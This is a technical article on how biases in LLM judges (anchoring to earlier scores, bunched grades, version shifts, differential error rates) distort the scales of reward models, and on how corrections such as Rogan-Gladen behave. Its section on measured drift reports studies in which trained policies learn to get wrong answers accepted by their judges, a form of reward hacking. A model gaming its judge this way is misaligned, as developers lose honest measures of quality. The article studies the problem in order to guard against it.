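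These changes did not always make the judges worse. Reversing the rubric slightly raised GPT-4o's correlation with human grades, from 0.615 to 0.623, and the full-mark reference answers gave some of the highest correlations in the study. A developer who improves the prompt halfway through labeling could therefore get better rankings but two different origins in one dataset. Reference answers with scores of 1 to 4 did more obvious damage, because three of the judges tended to score responses close to the reference's score, which would move the origin toward that score and shrink the unit.

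*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reports averages that show whether grades rose, fell or spread out, which an average absolute change cannot show. Judges who did not see the correct answer gave right answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and wrong answers 2.32. When they saw it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. Showing the answer therefore mainly stretched the scale, roughly doubling the gap between the averages from 1.59 to 3.30 points while moving their midpoint only from 3.12 to 3.25.

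In this case the larger unit comes from better judging, but it can still distort a reward if only some prompts have reference answers. Suppose a developer has reference answers for math problems but not for history questions, and counts scores of 4 or higher as "good". With these averages, a typical correct math answer would count as good, but a typical correct history answer would not. Human comparisons could not reveal the mismatch because they only compare answers to the same prompt.

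### Earlier scores in the prompt

A judge sometimes sees the results of earlier grading, for example when a model revises an answer until it passes. Psychologists call the pull of a previously seen number "anchoring", a term unrelated to the anchor labels that set a reward's scale. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured this pull in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, using eight judges and 20 fixed texts. The judges graded from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The researchers tested three versions of the prompt. The first contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. The second also said that the answer was a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, drawn at random from below 4. The third added only that the answer was a revision. In total, the researchers made 192,000 calls to the judges.

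Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when the prompt included an earlier score. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The share of passing grades fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and by 14 for GPT-4.1. All eight judges date from 2024 or 2025, so these drops may differ in size for current models.

The drop often behaved like a fixed deduction. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 without the added lines and 4.36 with them, and it made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. For a summary, however, a higher earlier score raised the new one. A fixed deduction moves the origin, and subtracting the dataset's average would remove it if it were the same for every response. But averaged over the judges, scores fell by 0.05 points for code reviews and 0.34 for factual answers, so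 after the subtraction, code reviews would still score about 0.3 points too high relative to factual answers.

Telling the judge to ignore an earlier score or label failed in one test and worked in another. On the summary, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, by 0.46 with a warning to disregard earlier scores, and by 0.63 with instructions to reason step by step. In the other test, GPT-4.1 classified 219 commercial messages that people had already sorted into three classes. An incorrect earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%, and the warning removed the loss. Leaving earlier scores out of the prompt is simpler and avoids the problem.

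### Bunched scores

Judges also tend to favor particular grades, though which grade varies between judges. In the tests by Li, Dou and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the responses under the ordinary prompt, and Mistral-Small gave a 4 more often than people did. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites other studies in which judges avoided the ends of the scale in favor of the middle.

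Percentile cutoffs can fail when a judge bunches its scores. Fang and colleagues intend the top quarter of responses to pass the upper cutoff and the bottom quarter to miss the lower one. With thresholds at −1 and 1, a group of typical responses then gets a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.48. But if a judge gives 55% of these responses a 5 and another 25% a 4, the 75th percentile is 5 and the 25th is 4, so 55% pass the upper cutoff and 80% pass the lower one. The two-anchor formulas then give a mean of 1.35 and a standard deviation of 2.79. The bunching moves the origin and nearly doubles the unit, even if the judge never puts two responses in the wrong order.

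Finer scores reduce this problem. Fang and colleagues' weighted sum of six grades has many more possible values than a single grade from 1 to 5, and so does an average of the digits weighted by their probabilities. Neither helps if the judge does not distinguish between the responses at all.

### Length and self-preference

Most research on length bias uses pairwise comparisons, and its results vary widely. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added harmless padding to answers and measured a verbosity bias of 0.547 for their smallest judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers roughly 541,000 judgments, reports a bias below 0.011 under a single pairwise rubric. The two studies measured the bias differently, and neither result shows how many points a long answer gains when a judge grades it alone.

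*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that AI judges' verbosity ratings of single responses had a correlation of 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. People evidently mean something other than a high word count by "verbose". A judge whose rubric deducts points for verbosity could therefore score long answers lower than people would, which is the reverse of the usual length bias. With either bias, the scale's origin would differ between long and short answers.

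Evidence that judges favor their own answers has weakened as researchers have added controls. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges used a rubric to score their own choices and those of other models. The raw scores suggested self-preference, but much of the gap came from two judges that rated almost everything highly, and some came from models whose choices really were better. After adjusting for this, the study found no significant self-preference on any dimension of the rubric. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared earlier findings with a baseline for how judges behave when they are unsure, and only 51% of those findings remained statistically significant.

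A judge can also rate its own work too low. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) had a model write survey answers that expressed an intended rating and then rate them. Its ratings were 0.23 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 0.46. A rating method based on text similarity was only 0.08 points too high on average, but its standard deviation was 0.93. Because scatter averages out over thousands of labels and bias does not, the noisier method could set a better origin.

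The rubric study found an average self-preference of zero but large differences between judges, so the average is a poor guide for a developer who uses only one judge. If that judge favors its own model family, it raises the origin for that family's answers, which can also change the order of responses to the same prompt.

### When a new model replaces the judge

Developers replace judges as new models come out. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of the same models score a fixed set of machine learning research proposals. The table shows the average change in score on 48 test proposals, in standard deviations, and how well each version separated sound proposals from flawed ones. For three pairs of versions, it also shows how much of the top 30% changed in a larger pool.

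| Old and new judge | Change in average score | Separation, old and new | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | 0.31 higher | 1.88, 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 and 4 | 0.30 lower | 1.00, 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2 | 0.65 higher | 0.73, 0.24 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 0.45 lower | 3.52, 3.11 | Not reported |
| DeepSeek flash and pro | 0.42 higher | 1.78, 2.12 | Not reported |

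Newer judges were not consistently stricter. Some of the turnover in the top 30% is random, because scoring the pool twice with the same version also changes the selection. Switching to the new version raised turnover above that random level by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

Zhang and Yang's classification of the changes fits rewards well. The change in Qwen's scores was mainly a shift in the scale's origin. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones 0.43 higher, with "weak" and "strong" defined by human reviewers' scores. This widened the gap between weak and strong proposals, so the scale's unit became larger relative to the reviewers' scores. But applying one rescaling to all the old scores explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed, so the order changed too.

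Mistral-Small 3.2's scores mostly failed to distinguish between proposals. It gave 93% of the larger pool the same score, which would put both percentile cutoffs at the same value. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and the number of defects it listed separated sound proposals from flawed ones. A developer who read a sample of its comments would have seen nothing wrong. The same model did not have this problem when scoring code reviews, and rewording the prompt partly fixed it.

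Recalibration helps when the new judge's scale differs from the old one's mainly in its origin. In the larger pool, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on 33% of accept-or-reject decisions, and a correction fitted on the 48 test proposals reduced this to 19%. But the correction converts the old judge's scores to the new judge's scale, and the new judge may be the one that is wrong.

Upgrading the judge doesn't guarantee more accurate scores either. On 200 technical answers with three quality levels, Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter version matched the human label 59.5% of the time and its 32-billion-parameter version 53%, a difference within the margin of error. For a reward model, the practical danger is mixing labels from different versions of the judge. If the old judge labeled the chat prompts and the new one labels the coding prompts, any difference in strictness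 gives chat and code different zero points on the reward scale.

### Absolute scores are harder to distract

The judge could also make pairwise comparisons, but these cannot set an origin and are easier to manipulate than absolute scores. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and recorded which one each of four open judges preferred. They then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering, and asked again. The preference flipped to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time in pairwise comparisons, but about 9% of the time when the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. For long-windedness alone, the rates were 35.2% and 9.25%. Separate scoring was harder to manipulate for all four judges and all three styles.

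In another test, the researchers used answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well, so the right verdict was a tie. When judges scored each answer separately, the scores tied 85 to 93% of the time, while pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of cases. This favors absolute scores only if the judge also separates answers that differ in quality, since a judge that gives everything a 4 would also produce many ties.

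These results support using absolute scores to rank answers. They are weaker evidence about the scale, because a flip occurs only when the rewritten answer overtakes the other one. Suppose two answers score 5 and 4, and flattery raises the weaker one to 4.8. That score is 0.8 points too high, but the audit records no flip because the order is unchanged. In the two-anchor method, this unrecorded error matters more than the flips, because human comparisons already help to protect the ranking.

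*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about relying on one judge. It estimates how reliably average scores distinguish AI systems, on a scale where 1 means all the variation reflects real differences. Reaching a reliability of 0.75 took 77 test items with one judge, or 30 with two. With a single judge, no number of items reached 0.80, because adding items doesn't average out that judge's biases toward particular systems. The study attributes this limit to scoring answers one at a time against a rubric, and finds that changing the rubric or the scale is cheaper than adding items or judges.

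### High agreement can hide a wrong origin

Many audits report how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores. If people grade four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge grades them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every grade is a point too high. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading with 110,571 calls, the judges' correlations all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, so the judges looked almost interchangeable. Yet the difference in how severely they graded was "the largest effect we measure", and the study concludes that such statistics "cannot see" it.

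The extra point lowers the ICC, but by less when the answers differ more in quality. The ICC is 0.77 for the four grades above, but 0.93 if the human grades are 1, 3, 5 and 7 and the judge's are 2, 4, 6 and 8. This helps to explain why, in Li, Zhao and colleagues' data on the 0-5 range, the ICC was only 0.52 for MT-Bench and 0.91 for sentence similarity, even though the judges came closer to people on MT-Bench. The average gaps were 8.5% of the range for MT-Bench and 10.2% for sentence similarity. Checking the origin of a judge's scale requires the average signed difference between judge and human grades, calculated separately for each kind of response.

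A judge's scores can be consistent without being accurate. *Reliability without Validity* describes two judges whose repeated verdicts agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability above 0.95, although both had a severe bias toward answers in a particular position. Experiments that change the prompt can show that a grade depends on the order of the rubric, but not which order gives the right grade. Determining that requires human labels, and *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) offers formal tests for gaps between human and LLM judgments.

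### A bounded scale can make a fair judge look biased

Some audits look for favoritism by taking the gap between two models' scores under one judge and subtracting the gap under another judge. This should cancel both the models' real difference in quality and each judge's general strictness. The design, which social scientists call difference-in-differences, can fail when the scale has a maximum score.

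Suppose model X's answers deserve 4.5 out of 5 and model Y's deserve 3.5. Judge A reports these grades, a gap of 1 point. Judge B is more lenient and adds a point to every grade, but the scale ends at 5, so it reports 5 and 4.5, a gap of half a point. Compared with A, judge B seems to favor Y by half a point. If B and Y come from the same company, this looks like self-preference, although B applied the same rule to every answer.

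The problem extends beyond a hard ceiling. Yamauchi (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, points out that the difference between two ordered categories is not well defined, because the step from "fair" to "good" may not equal the step from "good" to "excellent". Yamauchi's method uses an underlying continuous quantity instead. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, also call difference-in-differences problematic for bounded and categorical outcomes and review alternatives that compare ratios or odds.

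In *Identity-cued scoring asymmetry*, Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland found that judges scored their own model family differently from others. After they adjusted for each judge's strictness, the difference was smaller than the judge's own variation between repeated runs, and clearly smaller for three of the five models whose work the judges checked. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether the effect of earlier scores arose only because some texts already had nearly full marks. Among cases with scores between 3.0 and 4.5, the average drop was still 0.23 points, so nearly full marks could not explain the whole effect.

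A ceiling can also hide favoritism. If judge B favored X by half a point, X's grade would still be 5 and the audit would miss the favoritism. Although B's grades in the example involve no favoritism, B would still be a poor source of anchor labels because it halves the distance between a 3.5 answer and a 4.5 answer, which shrinks the unit at the top of the scale.

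## When the judge errs more on some responses than on others

A judge that makes more mistakes on one kind of answer than on another can reverse the apparent differences between them, whereas equal error rates make those differences look smaller. Epidemiologists have long studied the same problem in diagnostic tests, which can work better in one group of people than in another.

### Differential and nondifferential misclassification

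EFSA's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, from the European Food Safety Authority, gives the usual definition. Misclassification of a health outcome is nondifferential if exposed and unexposed people have the same probability of a wrong classification, and differential if the probabilities differ. A more precise version, which van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold give in *Reflection on modern methods* (2020), compares people whose true outcome is the same. Write T for the true label, O for the observed label and A for the group. The error is nondifferential if

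P(O = o | T = t, A = a) is the same for every group a.

For yes-or-no labels, this means sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group, though the overall error rate can still differ between groups. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 mislabels 14% of a group where 80% of the answers are good, and 26% of a group where only 20% are good.

For a reward model, the true label is the human reference label and the observed label is the judge's. The groups can be kinds of response (long and short), kinds of prompt (medical and historical) or policies. A policy is the language model trained against the reward, and the same model before and after training counts as two policies. A judge's error may be nondifferential between two kinds of prompt but differential between long and short answers.

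A judge's error can be differential even when the judge doesn't know which model wrote an answer. As van Smeden and colleagues point out, people with a strong family history of a disease may recall that history more accurately and also run a higher risk of the disease. The error then depends on the outcome even if researchers record the history before anyone falls ill. In the same way, a judge can pass more of one model's bad answers because they are more fluent.

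Turning grades into classes can also create differential error, a problem that van Smeden and colleagues describe for any continuous measurement. Suppose a judge grades answers from 1 to 10, and its grade is one point too low 20% of the time and one point too high 20% of the time, whatever the answer. The developer counts a grade of 7 or more as "good". If the good coding answers all deserve a 9, the judge labels all of them correctly. If the good history answers all deserve a 7, it labels 20% of them bad. The error in points is the same for both subjects, but the sensitivity is 1 for coding and 0.8 for history. Anchor labels come from applying such a cutoff to a judge's scores.

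### From the true rate to the observed rate and back

Let θ be the true share of good responses in a group and p the share that the judge labels good. The judge passes some truly good responses and some truly bad ones, so

p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)·(1 − Sp),

where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. Collecting the terms with θ gives

p = (1 − Sp) + J·θ, with J = Se + Sp − 1.

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often. The equation describes a straight line relating a group's pass rate to its true share of good answers. The intercept, 1 − Sp, is the pass rate of a group with no good answers, and the slope, J, is how far the pass rate rises when the true share goes from 0 to 1. The intercept and slope set the scale for pass rates as the origin and unit do for scores. Under nondifferential error, all groups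 lie on one line and the judge multiplies every difference in true share by J, whereas under differential error the groups lie on different lines.

Solving for θ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / J.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the formula to a rapid HIV test. Of 225 pregnant participants in a study in East Africa, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. A separate validation study put the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969, and correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, partly because the validation study had only 32 people without HIV. If J is 0, the pass rate doesn't depend on the true share, and the formula divides by zero. To compare groups whose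 error rates differ, Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to each group separately, using its own sensitivity and specificity.

### A comparison that reverses

Suppose 60% of short answers and 50% of long answers are truly good. The table shows what a developer would see with different judges and corrections, assuming equal numbers of short and long answers and enough data that random variation is negligible.

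| | Short answers | Long answers | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| Judge with Se 0.9 and Sp 0.8 for both | 62% | 55% | −7 points |
| Judge with Se 0.9 and Sp 0.9 for short, Se 0.95 and Sp 0.6 for long | 58% | 67.5% | +9.5 points |
| The same judge, corrected with separate rates | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| The same judge, corrected with pooled rates | 47.8% | 62.2% | +14.5 points |

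Suppose 60% of short answers and 50% of long answers are good. If the judge has the same error rates on both groups, and J (its pass rate for good answers minus its pass rate for bad ones) is 0.7, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7 and short answers still score higher. Now suppose the error rates differ. The judge passes 95% of good long answers and 40% of bad ones, but 90% of good short answers and 10% of bad ones. The pass rate is then 0.95 × 50% + 0.4 × 50% = 67.5% for long answers and 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% for short ones, so long answers score higher even though fewer of them are good.

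A developer who validates the judge without separating the answers by length finds a pooled sensitivity of 0.923 and specificity of 0.733. Correcting with these rates gives exactly the right overall share of good answers, 55%, which may reassure the developer. But the correction also divides the wrong gap of 9.5 points by a J of 0.656, which enlarges it to 14.5 points, so the developer would have done better to use the raw labels.

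The same error affects a reward model's scores. Suppose each label records whether a response reaches a threshold at 0, and the standard deviation of the reward model's scores is fixed at 1. The true shares correspond to mean scores of 0.25 for short answers and 0 for long ones. From the unequal judge's labels, the reward model would learn means of 0.20 and 0.45, and the pooled correction would change these to −0.06 and 0.31. Human comparisons can correct most of this error, but only between answers to the same prompt.

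### When a shared correction works

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to AI judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. Without a correction, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 overrates models whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above it.

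A test of the correction used Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs for six models. In each of 100 trials, the judge's error rates were estimated from a random 10% of the human-labeled pairs, and the correction was tested on the other 90%. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99% of the time. The formula is the same for these pairwise labels as for absolute labels.

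The correction also adds noise. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, raw win rates never put the six models in the right order, while corrected ones did in 37% of the trials. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the correction lowered the share of trials with the right order from 86% to 46%. When 40% of the pairs were used to estimate the error rates, the correction raised GPT-4.1's share too, from 61% to 75%.

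A random split gives both parts of the data the same error rates apart from chance, so this test provides little evidence about what happens when they differ. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues varied the true accuracy of the validation data from 25% to 75% while keeping the test data at 50%. The Rogan-Gladen correction remained unbiased, but prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the judge's average error measured on a few human-labeled items, became biased. However, the simulated judge had the same sensitivity and specificity throughout. Lee and colleagues note that this assumption can fail if length, style or prompt type affects the judge differently in the two datasets, and they suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses.

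Estimating the judge's error rates separately for each group of responses requires more labels, especially with more than two classes. A judge that sorts responses into bad, normal and good has six free error rates in each group, compared with two for a judge that gives yes-or-no labels.

### J and delta-J

A developer might hope to measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the cost of doing so. If group A's share is corrected with group B's error rates, the bias with unlimited data is

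[ θ_A·(Se_A − Se_B) − (1 − θ_A)·(Sp_A − Sp_B) ] / J_B.

With the rates for short answers as A and the pooled rates as B, the formula gives (0.6 × −0.023 − 0.4 × 0.167) / 0.656, or −12.2 points, which is the drop from 60% to 47.8% in the table. The formula divides by J, so the same mismatch produces a larger error when J is low.

Fiedler therefore proposes checking J for each model and delta-J, the difference between the models' J values, before trusting a correction. In simulations, one model was truly 5 points more accurate than the other, and the judge had a J of 0.3 for the weaker one. The shared correction worked better than raw labels when delta-J was 0, but at a delta-J of 0.3 it was more biased than the raw labels, and its intervals contained the truth less often.

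For a test on real data, Fiedler used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. Judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but not their final answers, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The table shows estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The shared correction used error rates measured on Qwen's answers.

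| Subject | J for Gemma and Qwen | True difference | Raw labels | Shared correction | Separate corrections | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.40, 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Biology | 0.09, 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Engineering | 0.34, 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |

In biology, the judge marked 99% of Qwen's correct solutions as correct but only 75% of Gemma's. The raw labels put Gemma, the better model, behind Qwen, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of −49 to −19. Correcting each model separately removed the false certainty, but the interval, −64 to +53, was too wide to show which model was better. Prediction-powered inference, with human labels for both models, ranked them correctly but overstated Gemma's lead, and its interval excluded the true value. Delta-J was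 −0.29, with an interval well away from zero, so a developer who checked it would have seen a warning.

In math and engineering, the intervals for delta-J included zero, but the shared correction still failed. Fiedler calls a delta-J near zero necessary but not sufficient, and the straight-line equation shows why. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 for one model, and a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 for another. J is 0.6 for both, so delta-J is 0. If half of each model's answers are good, the judge passes 60% of the first model's answers and 40% of the second's. A shared correction widens this false gap from 20 points to 33.

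Delta-J compares the slopes of the two lines, so it misses the difference here, which is only in their starting points. The engineering result has this pattern. The judge's specificity was clearly lower for Gemma (0.64) than for Qwen (0.80), while its sensitivity appeared higher for Gemma. A developer who wants to protect a reward's zero point therefore needs to compare sensitivity and specificity separately, a comparison that Fiedler's reporting checklist also includes.

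### Training can make the error more differential

A judge's error rates are measured on a particular set of answers, and training changes the answers. In the simplest case, it changes only the proportion of each kind. Suppose the policy moves from 50% long answers to 90%, and the judge is the unequal one from the worked example. The true share of good answers falls from 55% to 51%, but the judge's pass rate rises from 63% to 67%. Correcting the new pass rate with the old pooled error rates gives 61%, so the developer sees a 6-point improvement when quality fell by 4 points. Separate error rates for long and short answers would still give the right result, because the judge's error rates for each kind haven't changed.

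Training can also change which long answers the policy writes, as shown by the formula for the optimal policy under a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the reward is 1 for an answer the judge passes and 0 for any other. Training then multiplies the probability of every passed answer, relative to the failed answers to the same prompt, by exp(1/β), where β is the penalty weight. The odds that a bad answer passes and the odds that a good answer passes both rise by that factor. The results below are for a single prompt to which half of the starting model's answers are good.

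| Penalty weight β | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Truly good | Judge's pass rate | Corrected with the old error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 65% | 77% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 81% | 99% | 112% |

The judge gives each answer the same label as before, but its specificity collapses because the policy's bad answers are now mostly ones the judge has always passed. A corrected share of 112% is impossible, and Edwards and colleagues explain that such results reveal error rates that don't fit the data. An estimate of 81% when the true share is 65% is also wrong, but the error is harder to notice because 81% is a possible share.

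Quality improves in this example because good answers pass more often than bad ones and the policy can already write both. If the policy can't find good answers to a hard question, it can only replace bad answers that fail with bad answers that pass.

### Measured drift

Experiments on math problems have measured this drift directly, using the judge's verdict as the reward. With a reward model trained on anchor labels, the policy instead exploits what the reward model has learned from the judge. The experiments therefore show how the drift happens, but not how large it would be with such a reward model.

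In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The judges stayed frozen and saw no reference answers. Wang set each judge's cutoff at the start so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers, then kept the cutoff fixed. The table covers 6 of the 12 combinations of judge and policy.

| Judge | Policy size | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Accuracy on new problems, start and step 150 |
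|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 45% | 99% | 33%, 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 27% | 86% | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 16% | 47% | 33%, 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 22% | 54% | 61%, 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 28% | 76% | 33%, 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 27% | 89% | 33%, 21% |

The judges came to accept wrong answers more often in all 12 combinations, and average accuracy rose by no more than 4 points at any evaluation. One accepted solution was correct until it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so its lack of progress under the judges came from their errors. The smaller policy did not clearly improve with either reward. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start accepted fewer wrong ones by the end, but judges of about the same size differed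 widely.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured both error rates. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers and trained on the results. It accepted 72% of its answers before training and 94% after, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%. J fell from 0.31 to 0.06. Almost all of the fall was due to lower specificity, since the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after training. Before training, the Rogan-Gladen formula would have turned the 72% pass rate into an accuracy estimate of 21%, which is right. With those same error rates, it would have turned the 94% pass rate after training into an estimate of 92%.

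The trained model's wrong answers also misled judges that had no part in the training. J fell from 0.38 to 0.17 for a larger Qwen3 judge with 14 billion parameters and from 0.27 to 0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B, so replacing the judge after training would not have restored the old error rates. The effect can also occur without training. When a judge picked the best of 16 programs written by one model, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 points, although the programs it picked were correct barely more often.

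The drift does not always occur. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by suppressing its reasoning. When the model could reason and answered about 84% of problems correctly, the gap after training was only 9 points, and there was no inflation on a test of factual truthfulness. With Gemma 3 as both policy and judge, the judge's pass rate rose significantly in three of five runs.

Some errors are also hard for a policy to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty reward checks, reports that leaky tests for programming problems inflated the reward, but the false passes did not increase over 800 training steps. It also reports that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it was at the start, while judges with 92% or more improved it.

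With better judges, most of the optimization may thus go toward real quality. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares judges that reason before grading with judges that don't. Policies trained with either kind eventually got nearly the highest possible reward from their own judge. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, then graded the answers. By its grades, policies trained with non-reasoning judges exploited them severely, while policies trained with reasoning judges gave increasingly good answers. But gpt-oss-120b is also an AI judge, and Zhou's results show that different judges can accept the same wrong answers.

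For questions with a single checkable answer, changing the judge's procedure can keep its error rates stable. When Zhou required the judge to commit to its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, the judge accepted 1.2% of the trained model's wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. In another experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and its verdict served as the training reward. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during training. Open-ended responses, for which developers most need anchor labels, have no single answer to compare, so developers have to remeasure the judge's error rates on the current policy's responses.

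## What happened when reward models were trained on judge-set scales

When Fang and colleagues trained reward models on both comparisons and judge-made anchors, most ranked answers better than models trained without anchors. The experiments provide almost no evidence on whether the scales were right.

### Rankings mostly improved

The experiments used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and four datasets of roughly 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The anchors came from Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model, or from one of two language-model judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Three models without anchors served as baselines: a Bradley-Terry model trained on the share of raters who preferred each answer, another trained on the majority's choice, and a Gaussian model. The table shows how often each model picked the better answer in RewardBench, a benchmark of answer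 pairs, for eight combinations of dataset and model size.

| Dataset and model size | Bradley-Terry, shares | Bradley-Terry, majority | Gaussian | Skywork anchors | Pro anchors | Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7% | 75.9% | 73.2% | 82.1% | 78.4% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 69.0% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
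| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 87.6% |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 79.9% | 83.8% |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

Adding anchors to the Gaussian model raised its accuracy in 21 of these 24 cases. The anchored models beat the best of the three baselines 17 times, tied with it twice and lost to it five times. The gains were largest on MultiPref, the smallest dataset. They almost vanished for the 8B model on HelpSteer2, where the plain Gaussian model beat two of the three anchored ones.

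On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the advantage was much smaller. For the 1B and 8B models, the best anchored version scored 0 to 1.4 points higher than the best baseline. The results have no error bars, so a difference of a point could be due to chance.

With the 1B model, Fang and colleagues also reduced the number of anchors in steps to 10% of the total. At 50%, accuracy had dropped little and still exceeded that of nearly all the baselines. Fewer anchors may therefore be enough, but a judge that labels only half the original anchors still passes its systematic error into the reward model.

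### Pairwise measures ignore the scale

Fang and colleagues report two other measures, for which lower is better. The Brier score is the squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome, and cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. For the 3B model on HelpSteer3, Flash anchors improved the Gaussian model's predicted preference probabilities, lowering its Brier score from 0.168 to 0.141 and its cross-entropy from 0.644 to 0.457.

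Accuracy, the Brier score and cross-entropy depend only on the model's predicted probability that one answer beats the other, so a Gaussian reward model could have any origin and any unit and still score the same on all three. With a Bradley-Terry model, a wrong unit worsens the Brier score and cross-entropy because the model's noise is fixed, but a wrong origin has no effect.

Reward models with similar accuracy can score answers on very different scales. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested two 8B reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series on 3,004 answer pairs. The models ranked 80.3% and 83.0% of the pairs correctly, but the average gap between the better and the worse answer was 4.36 points for one model and 9.15 for the other. A developer who switched from the model with the smaller gap to the other, without changing the penalty for moving away from the starting model,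 would roughly halve the penalty's effect.

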